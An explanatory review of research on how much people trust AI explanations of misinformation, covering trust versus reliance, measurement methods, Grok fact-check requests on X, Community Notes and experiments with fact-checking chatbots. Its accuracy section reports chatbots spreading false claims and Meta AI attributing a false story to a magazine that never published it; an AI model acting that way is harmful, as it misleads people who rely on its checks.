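# User trust in AI explanations of misinformation: what raises it and when it is deserved

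## What trust in an AI explanation means and how it is measured

Misinformation is false or misleading material that circulates as fact. People can now ask an artificial intelligence (AI) system whether something they have seen is true, such as a chatbot, a search engine that writes its own answers, or an AI account that replies to posts on a social network. Research on user trust in these replies examines how much people believe them, which features of a reply raise or lower that belief, and whether people believe the accurate ones. The field draws on communication research, psychology and computer science, and took its basic vocabulary from older studies of autopilots and industrial automation.

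In a typical case, someone scrolling through a social network sees a post claiming that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never produce as much energy as went into building it. The reader doubts this and asks a chatbot, which answers "false" and explains that the post distorts a quotation. The original said that a badly placed windmill may never produce as much energy as it took to build, while one on a good site could do so within three years. The reply ends with links to a few news and fact-checking sites. The claim is real, and *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used it in an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking. The reply's format matches that of a chatbot built for *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), which gives its verdict first, keeps its reply under 300 words and cites at least three sources.

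The verdict is the AI's judgement on the claim, such as true, false or unverifiable. The explanation is the text the AI gives to support the verdict. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) warn about explanations from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Such an explanation gives reasons to think the answer is correct, but readers cannot assume it describes how the model arrived at that answer.

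### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, though in ordinary speech a reader who believes the windmill reply and a reader who acts on it both "trust" the chatbot. Trust is a person's stated belief that an answer, or the system behind it, is accurate and dependable. Reliance is what the person does with the answer, whether they adopt its verdict, change a belief, or do neither. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is the classic account of this distinction. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Attitudes shape intentions, but people can act on their intentions only as far as circumstances allow, so an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

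With chatbots, people often show the opposite mismatch, reporting little trust but relying on the tool anyway. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI as shallow and bad at mathematics but still used it, one of them because nothing else was available at two in the morning. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 on a seven-point scale of reliability, then followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Ratings and behaviour mostly moved together in that study, so ratings are still informative. When the two differed, the ratings were usually the better guide to how good the assistant was.

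In a fact-checking task, Warren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and following the AI's advice, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Their paper also reports negative correlations within each of its three experimental groups. These are hard to reconcile with the overall figure, so the 0.425 is best treated as a rough indication.

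Over-reliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Lee and See give examples of both from before chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers that could have helped them.

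Calibrated trust avoids both failures because it is high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. It depends on discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones or right AI answers from wrong ones. Someone who knows that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and feels 80% sure of every answer, has the right level of trust on average but cannot tell which answers are wrong. Lee and See therefore separated calibration, the match between trust and a system's capability, from resolution, how finely trust varies as capability varies.

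*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate people thought models were and how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes and did not include misinformation, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are now old. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. They were also only slightly better than chance at spotting correct answers. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they gave the right answer higher confidence about 59% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking the answers by the models' internal confidence scores, which participants never saw, raised this to 75% to 78%. The models therefore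 had information that could have helped people judge the answers, but the explanations did not convey it.

### Three kinds of measure

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate how accurate or believable an answer is. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, combined five such ratings into one score. If one group sees the answer with a link and another sees it without, the difference between the groups' ratings is the effect of the link on trust. Ratings work for any answer, including answers to political questions with no agreed solution. But a higher rating is desirable only if the answer is right, and an average over all answers doesn't show whether ratings rose for the right answers or the wrong ones. Ratings also don't show what people would do next, and someone can rate a system highly merely because it agrees with them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From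 Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and concluded that impressions such as trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice.

A second method measures trust in the claim rather than in the AI's answer. In experiments by He and colleagues, participants rated their trust in a news headline on a five-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust", questioned a chatbot about it, and then rated it again. Since the researchers knew which headlines were true, they could see whether trust rose for true headlines and fell for false ones. This measure is closer to the purpose of fact-checking than a rating of the reply is. But unless a comparison group rates the headline twice without the chatbot, researchers can't rule out that some of the change came from giving the headline a second look or guessing what the experimenters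 hoped to see. And when the AI is always right, improvement on this measure shows only that people moved towards the AI's verdict. An experiment must include wrong verdicts to test whether people would resist them. In the experiments by He and colleagues, some of the chatbots' verdicts were wrong, and people moved towards those as well.

The most demanding method gives participants a mix of right and wrong AI advice without telling them which is which. Kim and colleagues wrote the replies of a fictional model called Theta in advance, some correct and some incorrect, and observed how 308 people used them to answer difficult factual questions. Warren and colleagues did the same with fact-checks, half of them wrong, and participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. These two rates measure under-reliance and over-reliance separately, which neither of the other methods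 does.

Acceptance is also a flawed measure, because a person can agree with an AI without relying on it. Suppose a reader already believes the windmill post and receives a mistaken reply that confirms it. The traditional scoring that Raees and Papangelis describe counts this as over-reliance, although the reply did not change the reader's belief. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start.

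Most researchers now avoid this problem by running the experiment in two steps. Participants judge the claim alone, then see the AI's advice and may revise their answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review worked this way. Analysts can then look only at cases where the participant and the AI disagreed, and measure how often people who began wrong switched to right advice and how often people who began right rejected wrong advice. The method makes the experiments somewhat less realistic. Designers of decision aids use the same first step, which they call "cognitive forcing", to reduce over-reliance. A two-step experiment may therefore make people look more careful than they are on their phones, where they often ask the chatbot because they have no opinion yet.

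All of these methods suit a single claim and verdict better than a conversation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a user may accept a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation, or accept only one sentence, and that influence can build up over several exchanges with no clear moment of decision. They suggest recording more behaviour along the way, such as clicks on sources and follow-up questions. Logs of real conversations avoid the artificial set-up, but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes, they show what users typed next and reveal little about private beliefs and later decisions.

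### When extra trust pays: a worked example

Experimenters often make half of the AI's answers wrong so that they have enough errors to study. Real systems may be right much more often, or less often on some kinds of claim. Judging whether a feature does good therefore requires knowing the AI's accuracy as well as the acceptance rates from an experiment.

In an invented example, people accept 75% of an AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. After a new feature is added, they accept 90% and 80%. A rise in both is realistic, since Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. A judgement is correct when a person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The totals over 200 answers are as follows.

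| AI's accuracy | Feature | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Without | 120 of 160 | 24 of 40 | 144 |
| 80% | With | 144 of 160 | 8 of 40 | 152 |
| 50% | Without | 75 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 135 |
| 50% | With | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 110 |

The same feature adds 15 correct judgements for every 100 right answers the AI gives and removes 40 for every 100 wrong ones. Over 200 answers, that is a net gain of eight correct judgements if the AI is right 80% of the time and a net loss of 25 if it is right half the time. How people respond to each kind of answer is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the AI's accuracy. The feature breaks even when the AI is right about 73% of the time.

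Even the gain at 80% depends on how much harm the wrong answers do. People accept 24 more right answers, but they also accept 32 wrong ones instead of 16. If believing a wrong answer does more than one and a half times the harm of dismissing a right one, the feature does more harm than good. A misattributed film quotation is unlikely to do that much harm, but a wrong answer about a rumoured medicine dose easily could, especially if the reader passes the mistake on.

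Anyone who accepted all 200 answers from the 80%-accurate AI without judging them would get 160 right, more than either group in the table. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains that the more often people follow an AI, the closer their joint accuracy comes to the AI's own. When people follow it less often, their accuracy depends on which answers they follow. With an AI that is right two-thirds of the time, people who follow two-thirds of its advice could be anywhere from 33% correct, if they overrule it only when it is right, to 100% correct, if they overrule it only when it is wrong.

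The usual labels, overreliance and underreliance, can therefore mislead. With the feature, people do worse than the AI alone, which is right 80% of the time, and this suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet 32 of their 48 mistakes are wrong answers they accepted from the AI, which suggests that they rely on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in the research literature and proposed separating how often a person goes with the AI when the two disagree from how much the person loses by misjudging when to do so.

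A simplified version of their method, with perfect sorting as the ceiling, fits the table. Without the feature people accept 136 answers in all. If every one of those had been a right answer, they would have made 176 correct judgements; they made 144, a shortfall of 32. With the feature they accept 176 answers, could have made 184 correct judgements, and made 152. The shortfall is 32 again. All of the improvement came from saying yes more often, and none of it from choosing better. (Guo and colleagues set a lower ceiling, because even a perfectly rational person has only the available information to go on.)

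### Machine heuristics and surface cues

People accept wrong answers partly because they judge many replies by mental shortcuts instead of examining them. Some of these shortcuts are beliefs about machines, which communication researchers call machine heuristics. The positive heuristic is that machines are more accurate and precise than people, and the negative one is that they cannot make nuanced, subjective judgements. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), a study of content moderation, found that users who distrust other people tend to be more positive towards machines, and that political ideology and fear of AI also help predict which heuristic a person uses.

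One person can hold both positive and negative beliefs about machines. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which developed a seven-item scale for the concept, found that people label machines "expert", "efficient" and "fair" but also "rigid". In an experiment with 291 US adults, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, found that trust in a fact-checking system depended on how strongly its interface triggered each of the two beliefs. Liao argued, in a Penn State account of the work, that positive and negative views can cancel each other out, which would explain why simple comparisons of AI and human fact-checkers give inconsistent results. It would also fit an experiment with 480 people by Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), reported in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, in which AI fact-checks evoked a stronger machine heuristic than human ones but received lower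 quality ratings.

Other shortcuts rely on surface cues in the reply, which are anything a reader can notice without checking whether the answer is true, such as its length, fluency, confident tone, or the mere presence of figures or links. Judging by content means asking whether the reasons support the verdict and whether the sources support those reasons. A reader of the windmill reply who looks up the original quotation is judging content, while one who thinks "three years, that sounds precise" is relying on a surface cue. These two habits are connected by He and colleagues to the heuristic-systematic model, an established theory in psychology in which people choose between quick cues and careful thought according to the effort involved and how sure they need to be. A bare "false" label on a post encourages people to rely on quick cues, because careful thought would mean leaving the page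 to read elsewhere. A chatbot makes careful thought easier by giving reasons and answering follow-up questions, although the reasons may be wrong.

Making an answer easier to check does not mean that people will check it. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations and found that people had the most confidence in answers with long explanations, less in those with short ones, and the least in those with none. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the share of pairs in which people had more confidence in the right answer was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Warren and colleagues saw something similar with numbers. One participant wrote of siding with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", even though the researchers had removed the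 names of the sources.

A surface cue can still be useful when it matches accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues also varied the opening words of the explanations, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and people were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident. They then looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers of the ordinary explanations had. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most of them did not know the subject well enough to correct an answer they doubted.

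## Asking Grok and other chatbots whether a post is true

Much of what researchers know about how people check claims with AI outside the laboratory comes from X (formerly Twitter). Users who doubt a post can reply to it with "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the chatbot built into the site, posts an answer underneath. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs an account on X that works the same way. Because these exchanges are public, researchers can count the requests and read the answers, but they cannot see whether anyone believed the answers.

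### How a request works

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 exchanges from the first three months after X opened Grok to replies in March 2025. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads. Grok took a median of 2.7 minutes to answer. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, measured a median of 59 seconds in January and February 2026. But in the 2025 data, the typical request to verify a post came six hours after the post went up, by which time many people had probably read it and moved on.

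Anyone can read Grok's replies, but most reach only the person who asked and a small number of others in the thread. The median reply in the 2025 sample had 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts.

Most answers also give the reader little to check. Wack and Warren used the language model Claude to sort Grok's answers by the support they offered. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no support at all. To judge an answer without a named source or link by its content, readers have to redo the search themselves.

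### What people ask, and who asks

Checking claims is a common use of Grok but not the main one. Bobek and colleagues had a language model label each request by purpose. General questions made up 36.6% of requests, and attempts to verify something made up 17.8%. Debate, such as asking Grok who is right in an argument, accounted for 12.5%, and humour for 9.9%. Politics came up in 38% of the exchanges and entertainment in 35.5%. Fewer than half of the requests were in English.

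Wack and Warren collected only verification requests, finding 47,899 by searching for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this". This was a 10% random sample, which implies about 480,000 such requests in two months. Nine in ten answered requests were about whether a stated fact was true, 5% about whether an image or video was genuine, and 4.6% about whether someone had really said the quoted words.

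Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, tried to count every English-language fact-checking request to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The paper's September 2026 revision puts the total at 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren. An earlier version counted 1,671,841 and put fact-checking at 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. That share is well below the 17.8% in *Asking Grok*, probably because the two teams collected and defined requests differently. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reported that "is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, with 447,083 posts.

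Users' choice of bot differed by party. Rand, summarising the paper on Bluesky, wrote that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Both groups more often questioned posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate, so Grok did not reliably favour Republicans even though its users leaned Republican.

The paper also reports a survey experiment with 1,592 US participants. Reading an AI fact-check shifted people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when told it came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity. They also differed sharply in how much they said they trusted Grok.

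Disclosing Grok's name changed the response, so people were reacting partly to its reputation and not only to the explanation. A chatbot's reputation can differ from what it actually says. *AI's Political Architecture*, from the researcher's newsletter Free Systems, reports that Americans judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing among the major models of summer 2025, even though the people who ask it for fact-checks lean Republican. The researcher and his colleagues tested the effect of politics more directly, with left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots. Rand says beliefs shifted toward the fact-check, so the value of that shift depends on the bots' accuracy.

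### Community Notes on the same posts

A reader who doubts Grok's answer might check Community Notes, which lets X's users attach corrections to posts. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them, but most notes are never shown to the public. Columbia Journalism Review explains that X shows a note only if people who have disagreed about earlier notes agree that this one is helpful.

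Most questioned posts have no note. Wack and Warren matched 29,294 questioned posts with X's full public record of notes. Volunteers had written at least one note on 15.6% of the posts, and X displayed one on 3.3%. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. Bobek and colleagues had found a similarly small overlap in 2025 among posts on which users called Grok for any purpose. Of those posts, 4.9% had a note, and raters found fewer than one in five of the notes helpful enough to display.

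Notes also come later than Grok's answers. Of the 968 questioned posts that eventually displayed a note, only 55 had one before the first person asked Grok. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after that first request. People who ask Grok therefore usually have to decide whether to believe its answer with no other verdict on the page.

Readers who doubt an accurate post will probably never get a human fact-check of it, so a chatbot's reply may be the only one available. Volunteers can write a note that supports a post, but X's rules prevent such notes from appearing on the post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 of these notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none of them, although 60.6% of their ratings were "Helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. Professional fact-checkers seldom confirm claims either. Only 8% of the verdicts in a database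 covering 39 organisations were "true". By contrast, when Grok gave a clear verdict on a questioned post, the verdict was "true" 51.4% of the time.

Community Notes volunteers have been less active since Grok arrived. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the preceding three months to project how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a drop, but do not claim that Grok caused it. Bobek and colleagues found no significant association between the number of Grok requests on a post and whether it later received a helpful note. Grok could still be displacing volunteers, because those who quit would stop writing notes on all posts, including those nobody had asked Grok about.

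X began accepting Community Notes from AI accounts in September 2025. Indicator found that these accounts wrote about 18% of the notes rated helpful in the first weeks of January 2026, up from 11% in December.

### How often the answers are right

In the revised figures from Renault and colleagues, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts users had asked about. Verdicts from Grok-3, then the current model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

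The comparison suggests that Grok-3 agreed with the professionals about as often as they agreed with each other, on posts that were hard to classify. It does not show how often any of them was right, so the 42% disagreement should not be read as an error rate. If professionals differ on four posts in ten, even a flawless fact-checker would often disagree with them. An earlier version of the paper, which used 100 posts, put agreement at 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% among the fact-checkers. That gap was statistically significant, but it has almost closed in the revision.

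Comparisons with other judges reveal clearer errors. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one "true" and the other "false", on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated, so at least one of them was wrong on about one post in seven. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, cites the same paper's finding that, among posts Community Notes had found misleading, the bots called between 21% and 28% true. Some of these may not be real contradictions. Wack and Warren examined displayed notes on posts that Grok had called true, and 37.4% of those notes added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim.

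The figures from Renault and colleagues all describe bots from 2025. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested six chatbots in July 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. For each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, the testers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, and the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots pointed out the false premise.

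The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR counted mixed answers as failures. In one of these, Meta AI repeated a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and attributed it to a magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

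NPR also checked the first page of results from ordinary search engines, and counted a failure when the only relevant links repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left the false stories unchallenged less often than search engines did. The AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often, and Bing's failed most of the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave helpful context and links.

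NewsGuard's own testing found a similar figure for Western chatbots. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that ten of them failed to debunk pro-China false claims 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer. A refusal leaves a reader uninformed but gives them nothing false to believe, so it is weak evidence of misplaced trust. Refusals also matter for interpreting older results. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that chatbots were spreading false claims at twice the previous year's rate, partly because their makers had trained them to answer questions they used to decline.

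NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots only on false claims, so a chatbot that answered "false" to everything would have scored perfectly, even though it would be wrong about every accurate post. The failure rate of about a quarter is therefore not the error rate for a typical request on X, where roughly half of the clear verdicts are "true".

Chatbots' accuracy depends heavily on how people phrase the question. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on new BBC reports over two weeks in February 2026. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that accuracy was above 90% on many of the multiple-choice questions but dropped sharply when a question contained a mistaken premise. People who have just read a false post are especially likely to ask such questions.

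Chatbots do worse under stricter scoring. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions, and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A long answer can contain an error and still be right about its main point. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict which of six ratings the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. Letting the models reason or search the web helped little, but giving them selected evidence helped a great deal.

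Breaking news is also difficult for chatbots because good evidence is lacking. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found inaccurate and contradictory answers from Grok in a set of about 130,000 posts from the first days of the June 2025 war. One case involved an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that had more than 6.8 million views. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) documents correct and incorrect checks by Grok during the war that began in February 2026, some of which cited professional fact-checkers.

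Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this dependence on professionals by asking chatbots about false claims before and after it published its own articles on them. Grok and one Gemini model later used the charity's work to answer correctly that some images of Earth were AI-generated, but two other Gemini models kept giving the wrong answer. A chatbot may therefore deserve little trust on the day a rumour starts and more a week later, though its replies may look much the same.

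### Why frequent use is weak evidence of trust

Representative surveys provide more information about how many people use AI for news than about how much they trust it to check claims. Glauser noted in April 2026 that there was far less information about public views of AI fact-checking than about views of older methods. Stanford HAI cites figures showing that about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes. About half of those users had come across information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third had trouble telling true from false. These figures describe people who use chatbots for news even though they notice errors, or think they do. They do not establish the article's conclusion that people trust chatbots more than their reliability warrants.

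In a newer survey, from September 2026, Wack and Warren asked 1,000 US adults what share of the claims put to Grok it would call true. The median answer, weighted to represent the population, was in the 45% to 54% band, which matches how often Grok actually calls claims true. People evidently do not expect Grok to reject every claim. But someone could estimate this share correctly without believing any of Grok's verdicts.

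Usage figures are also a poor substitute for a measure of trust. Asking Grok is free and takes a few seconds, so it can be worth doing even for someone who thinks the bot is often wrong. People who ask have shown that they doubt the post, but not that they trust Grok.

Some users tag the bot to mock whoever wrote the post rather than to ask a question. Wack and Warren had Claude read each post and request without the bot's answer, and it classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question. Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous. The true share is uncertain, since "@grok is this true?" looks the same whether the writer is curious or mocking. Dropping the requests Claude had flagged barely changed Wack and Warren's main result, raising the share of posts judged true from 51.4% to 53.2%.

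Other users want support in an argument or protection from personal attacks. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) presents evidence that people can correct a falsehood with less hostility by calling on Grok than by confronting the poster themselves. People who do this may already be sure of the answer. Bobek and colleagues found that people who used Grok more than once were more likely than one-time users to bring it into a debate (18.6% of requests versus 10.3%) and less likely to ask it to verify something.

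Repeat use would be better evidence of trust than a single request, but the 2025 data show little of it, with 76.8% of users appearing only once. That figure overstates one-time use because the data are only a sample of the exchanges, and a regular user could easily appear in the sample just once. The data also cover the first months of a new feature, when many people were trying it out.

The choice between Grok and Perplexity is better evidence of trust than the total number of requests. Asking either bot takes the same effort, so convenience cannot easily explain why Republicans favoured one and Democrats the other. A difference in trust is the more likely explanation, because the parties also differ in how much they say they trust Grok. Habit and the people someone follows could still explain part of the pattern.

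## Chatbots that check political headlines with partisan sources

Posts on X show what people ask a chatbot, but not whether they believe the reply. Experiments can measure belief directly, and an early one used a version of ChatGPT that could not search the web. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 people in the US 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Half of the headlines favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it.

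In each of these groups, some people saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's fact-check under every headline, and some could click a button to reveal it. The journal's reviewers asked for a comparison with human work, so a year later the researchers recruited more people and showed them human-written fact-checks.

### How ChatGPT's doubts about true news did harm

The researchers produced the AI fact-checks by telling ChatGPT they had seen a claim that day and asking whether it was likely to be true. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave an unsure answer on the other two. It called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false, and gave an unsure answer on 13, typically replying that the event was possible but that it had no information about it. The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so the events they described may not have been in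 the model's training data.

Discernment here means the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Seeing ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant. Seeing human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points.

When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. When it gave an unsure answer about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. The first result comes from only four headlines and the second from two, so the exact sizes mean little. The 18 correct "false" verdicts produced no significant drop in belief, perhaps because many people already doubted those headlines.

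ChatGPT's reluctance to call headlines true limited how much it could help readers. Nearly all of the benefit from the human fact-checks, 15.6 of the 18.1 points, came from people believing more of the true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so it had little chance to produce the same gain. The comparison is not a clean test of humans against machines, though, because the human fact-checks opened with a plain verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, and participants were not told that people had written them.

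Letting people choose whether to open a fact-check did not help either, as their discernment was almost the same as with no fact-checks. People who opened a fact-check of a false headline were more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't, even when the fact-check correctly labeled it false. This difference probably reflects who chose to look, since some may have already believed the headline and wanted confirmation, or wanted to see whether the AI was wrong.

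DeVerna told the news site PsyPost that the ChatGPT version was outdated and that people saw only a single response (Dolan, 2025, *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*). Web search has since removed part of the problem. In the test of 15 models on PolitiFact's ratings, search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, though Gemini models did worse with it (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*). Much of GPT-4o's gain may have come from finding the answer already published, since 46% of its replies linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim.

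Search also gives readers a new reason to distrust a chatbot, because they can see which outlets it used. The GPT models cited sources that were mostly reliable but leaned left. A conservative reader might reject a correct verdict solely because of that lean.

### A live chatbot with a left or right slant

He, Horne and Nevo tested this possibility with 705 people in two studies. They built two versions of a fact-checking chatbot on GPT-5.1 with live web search. The left bot could use only left-leaning news outlets and the right bot only right-leaning ones, but both also had to cite a professional fact-checker such as Snopes where possible. Badges on each reply named the sources, and a panel showed the bot's searches. Participants could ask as many questions as they wanted, but most conversations were probably short, because the median session covered eight headlines in just under 20 minutes,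 or less than two and a half minutes per headline including the ratings.

All the headlines had appeared within the previous six months. The false ones came from fact-checking sites. Of the true ones in the initial pool, 62% came from Reuters and the Associated Press, and the rest were claims that fact-checkers had confirmed. A separate group of 356 people rated how good each story would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true. The researchers dropped the politically neutral headlines and drew 33 from each of the four combinations of true or false and left or right.

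The result for each headline is the participant's trust rating after the chat minus the rating before it, so someone who moves from 2 to 4 on the five-point scale scores +2. In study 1, the researchers assigned the bots. In study 2, participants read a menu that described each bot by example news outlets, chose one bot, and used it for all eight headlines. The average changes were as follows.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
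|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" (right) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" (right) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A one-point change is large on a four-step scale. Correct verdicts moved people in the right direction on both kinds of headline. The increase for true headlines matters most in practice because the old ChatGPT could not provide that benefit.

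Readers' trust in a true headline rose by roughly a point when the bot called it true and fell by roughly a point when the bot called it false. Their final trust therefore differed by about two points between the two verdicts.

People resisted wrong "true" verdicts better than wrong "false" ones. In study 1, the verdict "true" raised trust in a headline by 0.93 when it was right but only 0.45 when it was wrong, so people showed some discernment. They showed none with the verdict "false", which lowered trust by 0.78 when it was right and 0.96 when it was wrong. This is partly because people trusted the true headlines more to begin with, so those ratings had further to fall. But that cannot explain why a wrong "true" had a weak effect, since ratings of false headlines had more room to rise. Readers may be easier to persuade to doubt a sound story than to believe a dubious one. The comparison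 is rough because wrong verdicts were much rarer than right ones and were not spread randomly across headlines.

In three experiments with 1,313 people, Horne and Nevo (2025) found that readers also relied on simpler warning labels when deciding whether to trust news, even when the labels were wrong (*People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*). They argue that this habit is sensible because most warning labels people see are correct. How sensible it is to rely on a chatbot in the same way depends on how accurate the chatbot is.

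"Unverifiable" verdicts are harder to interpret. They lowered trust in true headlines in study 1 and slightly raised it in study 2, though not all of these changes were statistically significant. They lowered trust in false headlines in both studies, whereas ChatGPT's earlier unsure replies had raised belief in them. The wording could explain the difference, since "unverifiable" after a visible search suggests that the bot looked for support and found none, while ChatGPT's replies said that the event was possible.

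### Accuracy and the contrast with ChatGPT

Both bots were usually right. The left bot correctly labelled 90% to 91% of false headlines and 88% to 91% of true ones, depending on the study. The right bot correctly labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 86% of true ones. Its lower accuracy on true headlines matters because mistakes on those reduce trust the most.

The bot was accurate enough that the gains easily outweighed the losses on average. Leaving aside "unverifiable" verdicts, the study 1 figures imply that average trust in true headlines would rise as long as the bot got just over half of them right. But a reader who gets a wrong verdict is still worse off than before asking.

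He and colleagues give three reasons why their results were better than those for ChatGPT. Their bot could search the web and had instructions designed for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and people could talk to the bot instead of reading a fixed reply. The first reason is the most obvious, but a rough calculation suggests that better verdicts explain only part of the difference.

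Suppose people had responded to ChatGPT's mix of verdicts as strongly as study 1's participants responded to the new bots. With 15% of true headlines called true, 20% called false and 65% unsure, average trust in true headlines would have changed by

0.15 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.96 − 0.65 × 0.63 = −0.46.

For false headlines the change would have been

−0.90 × 0.78 − 0.10 × 0.49 = −0.75.

Trust would have fallen for both true and false headlines, but by 0.29 points more for the false ones, so discernment would have improved slightly. Discernment did not improve in the ChatGPT experiment, so people there must also have responded less to the verdicts they received, especially the correct "false" ones.

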